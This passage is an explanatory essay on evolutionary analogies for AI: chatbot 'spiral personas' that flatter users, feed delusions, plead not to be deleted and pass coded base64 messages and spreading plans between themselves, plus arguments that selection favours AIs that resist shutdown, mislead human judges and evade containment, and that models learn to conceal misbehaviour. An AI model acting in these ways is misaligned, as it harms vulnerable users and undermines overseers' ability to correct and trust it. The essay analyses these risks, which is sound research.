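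The model is a game with three players: a user, a machine and the user's environment. Each has two states. The user knows the task well or badly, the machine has a strong or a weak model, and the environment is complex or simple. In each round the user sends a prompt and receives a reply, and then each player's state may change, with a probability that depends partly on the other players. A learning program plays the user and gradually works out which prompts bring the most reward.

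Hu-Bolz and Stovold ran each version 50 times and used three measures. Entropy is the uncertainty about the state of the whole system. Mutual information is how much can be learned about one player's state from another's. If the user's state and the machine's state are each as random as a coin toss but always match, their mutual information is one bit, and if they are unrelated it is zero. Transfer entropy is how much one player's past helps to predict another's future, beyond what can be predicted from the second player's own past, so it can differ in the two directions.

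When the machine strongly influenced the user but changed slowly, entropy fell and mutual information stayed high. Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret this as the user and machine operating as a unit. With other settings, the user strongly influenced the machine but learned almost nothing from it, a relationship they call parasitic.

The simulation shows that certain assumptions are enough to produce a tightly linked pair, but not that real users behave this way, because the researchers chose the strength of each influence and had not yet calibrated the model with real data. Part of the result also follows from the set-up, since a machine that rarely changes is easy to predict. The researchers describe a spiral in which people who rely on the machine get worse at finding things out for themselves, and so rely on it more. The simulation doesn't test this spiral, because the strengths of the influences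 stay fixed during a run. A study could test it by following users for months and regularly checking how well they manage without the machine. Even if the spiral is real, it would not mean that the pair reproduces as a unit.

### Slow generations and easy switching

Rainey wrote in 2023 that transitions involving humans and AI were "imminently realizable". A government could impose a rule of inheritance quickly, but selection would take much longer to have an effect. If 1 percent of families had an AI that gave them 10 percent more children than other families, and every child kept the family's AI, it would take about 1,200 years for half of all families to have it, at 25 years per generation. Even if the AI doubled the number of children, it would take about 165 years. Lo and Zhao also find that transitions in their model can span several human generations, and *Cognition spaces* (2026)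 suggests that human–AI pairs might become a unit of selection only "over extended timescales". Companies now replace AI models within months, so a family's AI would be redesigned many times in 1,200 years, and any redesign could erase what the family had passed down.

Switching between AIs is a bigger obstacle. Rainey notes that people and their microbes would evolve as units if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and picked up none later. By the same standard, children would have to inherit their family's AI and keep it. If nine out of ten instead replaced it with one picked at random from those their parents' generation used, the 1,200 years would become about 12,000. In practice people would choose the product they liked best, so an AI would spread by appealing to customers, whether or not it helped families have children.

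A law could forbid switching AI systems, but it would have to last until people and AI depended on each other enough to stay together without it. Rainey considered a different scheme, in which laws would make human groups reproduce as groups, and found it hard to see how anyone could sustain the rules. He also worries that governments or religious groups would tamper with what children inherit. Firms avoid much of this difficulty because an owner can open a branch within months and choose its AI system.

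People can lose autonomy to AI without forming a new unit of selection with it. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that the two can still become more closely integrated, and distinguishes five levels of integration. At the lowest, people could give up the AI without reorganising how they think. At the highest, which nobody has yet demonstrated, a person and an AI would jointly maintain and revise memories of events. Repeated use can reshape attention, memory and judgement well before that point. Drivers who can't find their way home without a navigation app have lost an ability, even though the app remains an external aid that their children don't inherit.

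The early signs of dependence may therefore be worrying whether or not a merger ever happens. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's latest paper doesn't predict a merger and only clarifies how to recognise one. To recognise one in families, researchers would have to find that children keep AI systems resembling their parents' even when free to switch, and that differences between these systems affect how many children people have.

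## AI as a parasite: personas, devices and attention

A parasite gains from its host and harms it, so a navigation app isn't a parasite just because someone can no longer get home without it. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argue that smartphones are now parasitic on their users. Adele Lopez, an independent AI safety researcher, thinks that some of the characters chatbots play harm users while getting those users to spread them.

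### Smartphones: parts of the mind or parasites?

Brown and Brooks's 2025 paper, *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?*, responds to the extended mind thesis, the view that a person's mind can include objects outside the body. On this view, a notebook that someone relies on to remember addresses is part of their mind because it serves as memory. A phone seems to qualify too, but while a notebook contains only what its owner puts there, a phone's activity reflects "at least in part, the goals and desires of the companies" that made it and its apps (quoted in Downes 2025).

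In a summary republished by ScienceAlert, Brown and Brooks begin with the head louse, a parasite that feeds on human blood, causes itching and gives its host no benefit. Phones were more beneficial at first, helping people find their way, keep in touch and manage illnesses such as diabetes. But some of the most popular apps now serve their makers and advertisers more than their users. Companies design these apps to keep people scrolling, and they use data on the scrolling to capture attention more effectively. This harms users through lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders. Brown and Brooks conclude that the relationship between people and their phones has changed from mutualism to parasitism, as sometimes happens between species.

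In *Smartphones* (2025), a statement from her employer, the Australian National University, Brown says that users and phones are like hosts and parasites "at least some of the time". The qualification is necessary because whether a relation is parasitic depends on its net effect. Suppose a phone saves its owner four hours of errands a week and its apps waste three. The owner is still an hour ahead, so the relation is a mutualism, though a worse one than it could be. To show parasitism, Brown and Brooks would have to show that some people are worse off with a phone than they would be without one. The claim is easier to test for a single app, because someone can delete the app and keep the phone.

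As with chatbots, a company benefits rather than the device, and an economist could describe all this as a conflict of interest between a seller and its customers.

Biology is more useful for deciding what to do about it. On the Great Barrier Reef, small fish called cleaner wrasse eat parasites and dead skin off larger fish. Sometimes a wrasse cheats by biting the larger fish, which may then chase it away or stop visiting. Brown and Brooks infer that a host must be able to detect exploitation and respond to it. Phone users struggle to detect it because companies don't advertise how they hold attention and, as Brown observes in ANU's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, people feel they are gaining something the whole time. They also can't easily withdraw, because banks and governments have moved services onto phones. Brown and Brooks therefore favour collective measures,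 such as Australia's ban on social media for children below a set age, and limits on addictive features and the sale of personal data.

### From phones to chatbots

In *Artificial Intimacy News #18*, Brooks predicts that conversational technologies will behave like "social media on steroids", and points to OpenAI's announced plan to put advertising in free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT. Brown, however, finds it hard to know whether generative AI tools make people duller or free their minds for other things.

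The argument about dependence carries over easily to chatbots, but whether the company's interests conflict with the user's depends on how the company earns its money. If it charges a flat monthly fee, a longer conversation uses more computing power without bringing in more money, so the company has reason to seek renewals rather than longer use. If it sells advertising, longer use lets it show more adverts. Heavy users may also be the most likely to renew, so a subscription company may still have some reason to encourage long use, but the parasite comparison fits a free chatbot with adverts better than a paid one without them.

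Exploitation by a chatbot could also be harder to detect. People scrolling through a feed can see an advert between two photographs, but if a chatbot recommends a hotel, they may not be able to tell whether the hotel paid for the recommendation unless the company labels such answers. Responding should be easier than with a phone, since people can switch chatbots without losing access to a bank account, though switching gets harder as a chatbot stores more about their past. Trials are needed to find out whether chatbots do more harm than good, because the comparison with phones can't settle it.

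### Spiral personas

In 2025, Lopez investigated what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. She looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and a few other websites by hand, in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. She later said that she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and left many more unrecorded. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published on the forum LessWrong that September, she concluded that psychosis was the exception in a much wider pattern, in which chatbots took on personas and users then acted in ways that promoted them, including by bringing out more of them in other people's chatbots. A persona here is a character with a stable manner and stated aims that a language model sustains across conversations. Lopez called these spiral personas because their messages constantly return to "the Spiral", a vague symbol of AI unity, self-awareness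 and growth.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025. A few then appeared, followed by a sudden rise at the start of April. She mainly suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. Pollak, in *Spiralware*, instead points to an update that let ChatGPT remember past chats and to the period when GPT-4o flattered its users most. Lopez dates the memory update to 10 April, and the most flattering version came out in the last week of that month. Neither could have caused the posts written in early April, though both could have added to the rise. The March update fits the dates better, but other events in March, such as a seed prompt becoming popular, might also fit.

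The vast majority of the cases appeared to start with GPT-4o. Lopez suspects that users who try can get a spiral persona from almost any model, but that GPT-4o was nearly the only one to produce them unprompted. Once a persona existed, most large models could continue it, and the chatbot often suggested moving to another company's model. She found very few cases without ChatGPT, one of which apparently involved only the Chinese model DeepSeek.

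Lopez describes a typical case month by month, though she warns that the timing and order vary. In April, someone with an ordinary Reddit account reports that their AI has "awakened". By May, the user is posting long statements by the persona about its own consciousness, and posting less and less about their old interests. The pair call themselves a "dyad", and the relationship often becomes romantic. A project follows in June. By July, the AI may be writing almost every comment, and two users may paste messages back and forth so their personas can talk to each other.

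The projects matter most to the claim of parasitism because a persona could spread through them. Some users publish "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out a spiral persona in any chatbot. Others make "spores", files that describe one persona so that it can continue in a new chat or a different model. Users also start online communities, campaign for AI rights, and post manifestos, many with the stated purpose of getting into the training data of future models. In *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update for the nonprofit CivAI, Lopez estimates that about 30 percent of cases involve a project.

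She reserves the word "parasitic" for cases that harm the user. She thinks most do, mainly because the persona reinforces false beliefs, including an inflated sense of the user's own importance. She calls this flattery parasitism when it also helps such personas multiply. The 2026 update adds that most of these personas push users towards mania and cause addiction to the chatbot. But she considers many cases benign, and says the effects range from preventing a suicide to causing one.

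### What public accounts can support

Lopez's cases are good evidence that the phenomenon exists. They also show that many accounts shared a vocabulary, and roughly when those accounts began posting it. They can't show how many chatbot users have such an experience or what share of them come to harm.

People who post about their personas are a self-selected group. Suppose 1,000 people awaken a persona, 100 of them write about it in public, and 60 of those 100 come to harm. A researcher reading Reddit will conclude that most cases are harmful. But if only 45 of the other 900 come to harm, the true rate is 10.5 percent. Lopez's method could not distinguish this situation from one in which 60 percent of all 1,000 came to harm. Posting is also part of what she was trying to explain, and a search of public posts will mostly find personas whose users publicise them, even if most personas are never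 mentioned outside a private chat.

Lopez names heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors of meeting a spiral persona. To support this, she would need to know how common these factors are among similar Reddit users who talk to chatbots but never meet such a persona. Without that comparison, the factors may just be common among people who write about consciousness on Reddit.

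The total is even less certain. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian retelling of a report in The Verge, says she estimated about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, which would mean about one case for every 19,000 users.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers found delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of the users' messages and found chatbots misrepresenting themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of the chatbots' messages. These findings support Lopez's description of how bad cases unfold, but they don't show how common such cases are, because the researchers chose people who had already reported harm, many of them from a support group.

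### Parasitism or misguided altruism?

A commenter on Lopez's post thought she had left out the obvious explanation. The personas' messages describe a sentient being in distress, and someone who believes them may post seeds and manifestos for the same reason that people send humanitarian aid. The commenter argued that this would be misguided altruism and, unlike infection by a parasite, voluntary. Describing the texts without the beliefs is like describing Christianity as an odd kind of writing that infects people, without mentioning that Christians believe it is true.

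Lopez replied that consent makes no difference. An ant infected with a *Cordyceps* fungus, which takes over its behaviour, might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. She accepted that users act mostly from altruism and curiosity, but thought many also act from self-importance that the AI encourages.

She is right that a host's motives don't decide whether it is harmed. A small bird that feeds a cuckoo chick loses its own brood, however willingly it works. But the objection still damages the analogy, because people can recover by learning that a belief is false, which an ant infected by a fungus can't do. CivAI describes a user who believed for six months that an AI might be conscious. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged the claims. The user then asked ChatGPT whether any of it was real, and gave up the belief when it replied that it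 had been trying to please. The altruism explanation predicts recoveries like this one, and it also predicts that texts will spread if they persuade readers that somebody needs their help.

Whether an AI persona is a parasite also depends on what counts as harm. Volunteers give up their evenings for a charity, but we don't call the charity a parasite. Lopez doesn't think it inherently wrong to befriend an AI or to believe that it has some self-awareness, so the harm must lie in other false beliefs, or in what the user loses by acting on them. She said that many cases were borderline, but readers can't check her judgement that most cases are harmful, because she withheld details of individual delusions to protect people from hostile attention.

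### The text pattern as the parasite

Lopez treats the persona as the parasite and the language model as the material it lives in. Raymond Douglas disagrees in *Persona Parasitology* (2026), arguing that the thing being copied is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is a symptom of this pattern. He compares the pattern to a virus, which can't move or act by itself, or to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way.

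This distinction lets Douglas separate what a persona appears to want from what its text does. A cough can spread a virus whether or not the person coughing means any harm. A persona might express nothing but goodwill, perhaps sincerely, while the text that produces it harms its users as it spreads. Expressions of suffering might help it spread, because people respond to them. So a persona's kindness is weak evidence that the pattern behind it is safe. We can make the same point in plain language about chain letters, which kind people often forward, but it is easy to miss when a chatbot is pleading not to be deleted.

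Douglas then borrows from parasitology the idea that the way a parasite spreads affects how much harm it does. He describes four routes.

| Route | What happens | Biological comparison | Expected harm to users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ongoing relationship | A user returns to the same persona for weeks or months | Close contact | Low |
| Evangelism | A user posts seeds and founds communities | An intermediary that carries the parasite, as a mosquito does | Higher |
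| Training data | A manifesto on the web enters the training of later models | Contaminated soil or water | Highest |
| AI to AI | Models pass the pattern to one another | Close contact between AIs | Unclear, because human hosts play no part |

Douglas expects long private relationships to favour milder personas, since the persona depends on the user coming back. This is the weakest of his four comparisons, because close contact spreads measles by exposing new hosts, whereas a persona that stays with one person persists without reproducing. It reproduces only if each new chat counts as a new host, and then the human is more like the environment in which the hosts are infected.

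A pattern that spreads through users' evangelism needs users who function well enough to post. Douglas adds that visible distress could put readers off, or could attract attention and help the pattern spread. If the pattern spreads through training data, the user only has to upload the text. If it spreads between AIs, harming people doesn't hinder it. Douglas leaves open whether selection would favour such harm, but notes that many of the worst human pandemics began in animals.

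### How much harm helps a parasite spread

A simple formula shows why the route could matter. Biologists call the harm a parasite does to its host "virulence". Here, let *v* measure virulence as the daily rate at which that harm ends an infection, for instance by killing the host, and let *m* be the daily rate at which infections end for other reasons. An infection then lasts 1/(*m* + *v*) days on average. Suppose that taking more from the host helps the parasite reach new hosts, but with diminishing returns, so that daily transmission is proportional to √*v*. Total spread per infection is daily transmission multiplied by duration, so it is proportional to √*v*/(*m* + *v*).

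A more harmful parasite spreads faster but loses its host sooner. The best balance is where the slope of the formula is zero, which happens when *m* + *v* = 2*v*, or *v* = *m*. The table gives the relative spread for four levels of virulence.

| Virulence *v* per day | *m* = 0.01, host needed | *m* = 0.05, host needed | *m* = 0.01, host not needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0025 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5 |
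| 0.01 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 50 |

Raising *m* from 0.01 to 0.05 shortens the time an infection would last if the parasite did no harm from 100 days to 20, and raises the most successful virulence from 0.01 to 0.05. Virulence rises because a parasite gains little by sparing a host it will soon lose anyway.

For a persona, *m* would cover boredom, bans by moderators and the retirement of a model. The formula therefore has the awkward implication that cutting relationships short favours the more harmful patterns among those that remain, although it also reduces the spread of all of them. Suppose each infection produces 0.3 new ones for every unit of spread in the table. At *m* = 0.01, the best strain produces 1.5 new infections and grows. At *m* = 0.05, the best strain produces only 0.67 and dies out.

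When spread doesn't depend on a living or functioning host, harm to the host doesn't limit it. The *v* in the denominator disappears, leaving √*v*/*m*, which has no maximum. Every fourfold increase in virulence doubles the spread. For example, a manifesto on a website can enter a training set while its author is in hospital. Only *m*, the rate at which people take such pages down or filter them out, still limits the spread.

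This result applies fully only if one upload is enough. If the amount of text matters, the author's health still matters too, because someone who posts for a year will leave more text than someone who breaks down after a week. Douglas mentions research suggesting that the amount of text needed to corrupt a model doesn't grow with the size of its training set, which makes a single burst of posting more worrying.

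The square root is an assumption too, and nobody seems to have measured the equivalent for personas. If transmission rose in direct proportion to *v*, more harmful personas would always spread more, even where the host is needed. If harm didn't help transmission at, all, the mildest persona would spread most where the host is needed, and harm would make no difference elsewhere. The formula also ignores any harm that leaves the user able to post. A persona that causes someone to lose their job might spread faster, because the user would have more time to post.

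### Differences that Douglas accepts

Douglas lists several reasons why his predictions might fail even if the general idea is right. People can mix text patterns far more freely than genes mix in nature, for example by pasting half of one seed into another, so lineages may be too mixed to specialise. He guesses, though, that a persona's strong sense of identity makes mixing harder. Models also change within months, so a pattern may have to work on many of them or disappear. People also control the training, the models' behaviour and the platforms, whereas no host in nature can redesign its own body.

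He also acknowledges that parasites don't strategise, while language models can do something like reasoning. Lopez found a conversation between two personas in base64, a standard encoding few people can read at sight. One of the messages CivAI reproduces gives a timetable for spreading the pattern: three short posts a day on X, one comment a day on Reddit and two articles a week on Medium. If a plan like that worked, its success would owe more to design than to selection among random variants. Douglas replies in the comments on his post that selection may still explain much of the success, because no single AI can foresee which texts will catch on.

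### The predictions in late 2026

Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to its own route and audience. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, he would count that as evidence against strong selection. No systematic test of this or his other predictions is known, but some scattered evidence points against his view. Știrile ProTV describes the personas' doctrine as strikingly constant across users and models. Lopez found that one user's projects often combined several forms of spreading, and Douglas had said that heavy mixing of routes would count against the parasite view. However, most of these observations date from 2025, and researchers who identify cases by their spirals would miss a strain that no longer used them.

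Douglas next predicted that features which help a pattern spread, such as seeking continuity and demanding AI rights, would persist, while decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols would drift. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that propagate themselves among AI agents, found both kinds of feature in the agents' messages, which discussed consciousness and persistence but also resonance, frequencies and a coming "great convergence". This isn't the separation he predicted, but the researchers trace these themes to the prompts that started the spread, so their reappearance doesn't show that selection kept them.

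Douglas also expected that if companies suppressed spiral personas, evasive ones would appear within months. Companies have at least made models less obliging. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes a test called Spiral-Bench, which ran 20-turn conversations between each chatbot and a second model playing the user. GPT-5 flattered the user and escalated much less than GPT-4o, and pushed back more. Știrile ProTV reports that newer models are more cautious but not immune. This could mean that subtler patterns are evolving or that the old ones work less well. Coded messages don't show that personas evolved in response to suppression either, since users were already posting them in mid-2025, before GPT-5 came out.

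Finally, Douglas expected harm to split into two clusters, with many quiet, nearly harmless cases, some dramatic ones and few in between. He was least sure of this prediction. To test it, researchers would need a sample that includes people who never post or complain, and neither Lopez's accounts nor the logs of 19 harmed users provide one.

### Contagion or a common source?

All of Douglas's predictions assume that spiral personas resemble one another because users and models copied the pattern. But cases can also look alike because they share a source. A contaminated well can give hundreds of people the same symptoms without any of them infecting each other, and the illness stops when somebody closes the well.

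Some of Lopez's own findings suggest that the cases came more from GPT-4o itself than from users copying one another. In 2025, she wrote that the few transcripts she had found often began with a seed. But her 2026 update says that the behaviour usually seemed to arise spontaneously, and that the themes often appeared independently, which annoyed users who thought others had stolen their insights. If more than half of all cases began without copying, the average case led to less than half of another one. A contagion that weak dies out unless something keeps producing new cases. SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech account of the same report in The Verge, adds that many of the accounts got practically no response.

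Lopez has also brought out similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* notes that the model's training data end in August 2024, before the wave began. So the model can't have learned the pattern from the 2025 posts, though Lopez's prompts may have supplied some of it. Anthropic had noticed a related tendency in Claude Opus 4, which drifted into mystical talk in conversations with itself.

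Several explanations do not involve contagion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which a chatbot that agrees too readily leads even a perfectly rational user into false beliefs. A comment on Douglas's post suggests that vaguely spiritual nonsense is common in training data and holds some people's attention, so a company that trains a model to please users may teach it to produce more of it. In these accounts, the resemblance comes from training, and the users' posts are a by-product.

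The decline after GPT-4o's withdrawal also fits a common source. OpenAI retired the model on 7 August 2025 and restored it within days after users protested. By March 2026, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals. SMARTmania links the silence to GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT in February 2026. It also says that about half continue, so this may be the same count with a different explanation. Some of the accounts would have gone quiet anyway, because people lose interest in most things they post about. Lopez didn't track a comparable group, such as users newly interested in astrology, that would show how many.

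Spiral personas can be contagious even if most cases began separately. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half produced such a persona, and users have carried personas from ChatGPT to Gemini, Grok and Claude. The main remedy for a common source is to change how companies train and test their models. To limit contagion, Douglas suggests filtering spiral texts out of training data and adjusting how models use memory and respond to personas that users define. He worries about going too far, because it would be sad to strip models of all personality, and training them to deny having a persona might backfire.

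## AI as a rival population: selection and competitive exclusion

AI would be a rival to people if it competed with them for resources that both need. It could do this without living off people, as a parasite would, or wishing them harm. The argument is that selection will favour AI systems that are good at acquiring resources and staying in use, and that people could lose those resources to them. Evidence for the first claim is not by itself evidence for the second, because many competing species coexist.

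### From market competition to selfish traits

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued for the first claim in 2023. He thinks AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions: AI systems differ, new ones resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data, and some spread more widely than others. He compares them to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and stopped working with many websites. Chrome did so well that Microsoft later built its own browser on the same technology, so Chrome's design spread without biological reproduction.

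His second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an entity's own information at the expense of others. This requires no ill will. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs has more cubs of his own, because their mother is soon ready to mate again. Similarly, if one company tells its AI never to break the law and another only tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options. It may well earn more, and other companies will then copy it or lose business. An AI that is hard to switch off should also outlast one that is easy to switch off.

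A small advantage can be enough over many generations. Suppose 1 percent of companies use the less scrupulous AI, and it spreads 5 percent faster per generation than its rival. It will reach half of the companies after about 94 generations. That takes nearly a century at one generation a year and only eight years at one a month, and Hendrycks expects AI generations to become much shorter than that. But if fines for breaking the law and lost customers outweigh its 5 percent advantage, the less scrupulous AI will decline.

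Hendrycks also doubts that the usual reasons for cooperation will protect people. Animals often help relatives, who share many of their genes, but people carry no copies of an AI's code. Animals also help those who can return the favour, and he expects people to have less and less to offer AIs.

His definition of selfishness is so broad that it covers many cases in which an AI takes over someone's job, and it would also cover a tractor that did the same. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, even applies the word to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less understandable AIs. Market competition will spread whatever companies adopt, but we need separate evidence that they will adopt harmful traits. The evolutionary argument is most useful where nobody intends the result. For example, a company that keeps whichever assistant has the highest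 renewal rate is selecting for everything that raises renewals, including being hard to remove.

The argument from selection differs from the more familiar argument that an intelligent system with almost any goal would protect itself, because it couldn't pursue the goal once switched off. Selection doesn't require the system to reason about anything. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, considers the argument from goals weak and speculative, but calls selection a proven source of selfish and aggressive creatures.

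### When AI systems design their successors

Selection doesn't always make a population fitter. In 1930, the biologist Ronald Fisher showed that average fitness rises if there is no mutation. When generations don't overlap, the rise equals the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. In the earlier example, half of a population had three offspring each and half had two. The average was 2.5 and the variance 0.25, so the average should rise by 0.1, to 2.6. It does, because the more fertile half grows to 60 percent of the next generation.

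Fisher's result can fail when offspring differ greatly from their parents, as they might if AI systems designed their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as a branching tree of programs, in which each program designs the next ones and people decide how much computing power its descendants receive. Fitness in this model can keep falling towards zero. This happens, for example, if every program designs only one successor and each is worse than the last, because there are then no better alternatives to select.

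A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but its descendants all have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1.5 and designs descendants as fit as itself. After ten generations, the first line has grown threefold and the second about 58-fold. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest value the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself.

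The program with the highest fitness may not be the one people want. Suppose human judges give one program 6 points for real ability and 3 more because it misleads them, while an honest program earns 8 points for ability alone. The misleading program wins by 9 to 8. Harris concludes that if deception adds to fitness in this way, selection will favour both deception and ability. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgement. This removes the reward for misleading a judge, but an objective task can still omit something people care about. In his model, catastrophic outcomes remain possible even at maximum fitness if there is no limit to how bad things can get for people.

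Harris's programs can't communicate or change their designs in response to human behaviour. His results therefore clarify the logic of selection among self-designing systems but don't show how likely any outcome is.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels ask when AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems spread in an open environment, and traits that help them persist and multiply become more common.

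Researchers already breed software. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve the instructions people give to language models by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs out of basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think this system is edging towards the ecosystem scenario because it also improves its own ability to write code. But people still choose the tests, which is part of Boudry's argument that AI is a domesticated population.

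Müller and colleagues don't think breeding AI systems is safe. Farmers have bred cows to give more milk, which doesn't help them escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help the systems evade control. This difference is real, but being better able to escape doesn't necessarily make an AI system more inclined to do so.

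Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, and so may miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, a company that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, there will be about ten such failures daily.

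The two scenarios are also hard to tell apart. A company may select for obedience, but people who download and modify its model may select for holding users' attention or getting past filters. Rana and Singh argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators can't act on the distinction until someone defines measurable thresholds. They want assessments to cover the whole system around a model, because a model that can't evolve by itself might evolve inside a system that copies, alters and selects it.

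### Parasites in a sealed world

Some of the evidence for the ecosystem scenario is more than 30 years old. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Tom Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, complained that biologists had only one example of life to study, the life on Earth. He created another in a simulation called Tierra. He placed a single program that could copy itself in a block of computer memory. Its descendants needed memory and processor time. Random changes altered their instructions, and when the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed old or faulty programs. Ray didn't score the programs, and the successful ones were those that left copies.

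Parasites soon evolved that had lost the instructions for copying but could reproduce by running those of a neighbour. Because they were shorter than their hosts, they could copy themselves faster. But as parasites became more common, hosts became scarcer and many parasites failed to find one. When Ray ran the system without mutation, the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles.

Some hosts then became immune. As Ars Electronica explains, they stopped storing information about their own size and location, so a parasite that ran their code lost track of its own. These hosts therefore had to re-examine themselves before making each copy. In some runs, parasites overcame the defence by re-examining themselves too. Both sides were then doing extra work, an example of the wasteful arms races that Hendrycks warns could harm AI systems as well as people.

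Other hosts became hyper-parasites, which let a parasite run their code and then used its processor time to copy themselves. Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger that this was like a neighbour rewiring your electricity supply to the house next door while you kept paying the bill. Later hyper-parasites could reproduce only in cooperating groups, whose members passed control of the processor to each other. Then cheats evolved, which took control and kept it. Ray (1995) emphasises that all these relationships emerged from one ancestor containing only the code for self-replication.

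Tierra shows that exploitation can evolve without intelligence, intent or a programmer who wants it. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg say that parasites seem inevitable in evolving systems of replicators. Müller and colleagues point out that the rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals far more complex than itself. An evolving AI might therefore become dangerous well before it was as intelligent as people.

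Ray built self-copying and mutation into Tierra from the outset, so it doesn't show that AI systems will start to evolve in this way. Its parasites exploited only other programs, so it doesn't show that such systems would harm people either. The programs ran on a simulated computer with its own instruction set and couldn't have spread to ordinary machines. The designers' rules also shaped what each program could take from the others. Tierra's programs could run their neighbours' code, whereas those in a later system, Avida, had protected memory and earned rewards for solving logic problems. Conflict also appeared in Avida, and experiments with hosts and parasites there repeatedly produced more complex functions.

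The simulations therefore support the claim that if programs copy themselves with inherited differences, and nobody chooses which ones survive, some will probably exploit others. They don't show how close AI is to meeting the first condition, though Müller and colleagues' reply cites tests in which AI systems have already copied themselves.

### Inheriting what a system has learned

An AI system could pass on what it had learned, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built up at work. Engineers or the system itself could write the improvement into the next version, so learning and redesign would supply the variation on which selection acted. Developers can also merge models or move a small add-on from one to another.

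Rob Brooks's article *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) explains that a language model might work out what it needed in order to spread and find the code online. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated lineages. This kind of sharing therefore does occur in nature, although TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* calls it impossible there.

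The gain in speed could be very large. Suppose one random change in a million is useful and a population produces 1,000 variants a day. Finding a useful one will take nearly three years, on average. If the systems can predict useful changes well enough that one attempt in 100 succeeds, they will find about ten a day.

Defenders can use the same shortcut, since a company can send a repair to every copy it controls without waiting for the repaired version to outbreed the others. Evolution is also less necessary to explain the danger when an AI can plan ahead. An AI that works out how to escape and installs the code to do it would be just as dangerous if it had no rivals or descendants.

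Müller and colleagues compare recent changes in how AI systems store and combine information to a major evolutionary transition. They acknowledge that people still maintain these systems and that limits on deployment prevent open-ended evolution. Brooks replies that increases in complexity and new ways of organising information also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition.

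### The lesson from antibiotics

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect attempt to contain an evolving AI would likewise be "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because the variants that survived would be those best at avoiding containment.

Suppose there are a million unwanted copies of a program, and one in 1,000 has an inherited trait that helps it hide. Each search removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and no copies reproduce between searches.

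| | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| After one search | 9,990 | 500 | 5% |
| After two searches | 100 | 250 | 71% |
| After three searches | 1 | 125 | 99% |

Although control is imperfect, three searches remove more than 99.9 percent of the copies. But if the survivors double in number between later searches, removing half of them each time only keeps the population steady.

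Selection for evasion requires copies that reproduce and pass on their ability to evade. A filter that blocks a chatbot's answer creates this selection only if the blocked version ends up with fewer copies. In the experiment cited by Lo and Zhao, models learned to conceal misbehaviour when researchers penalised it. This is only partly comparable to antibiotic resistance, because training changed the models themselves, whereas an antibiotic changes which bacteria survive.

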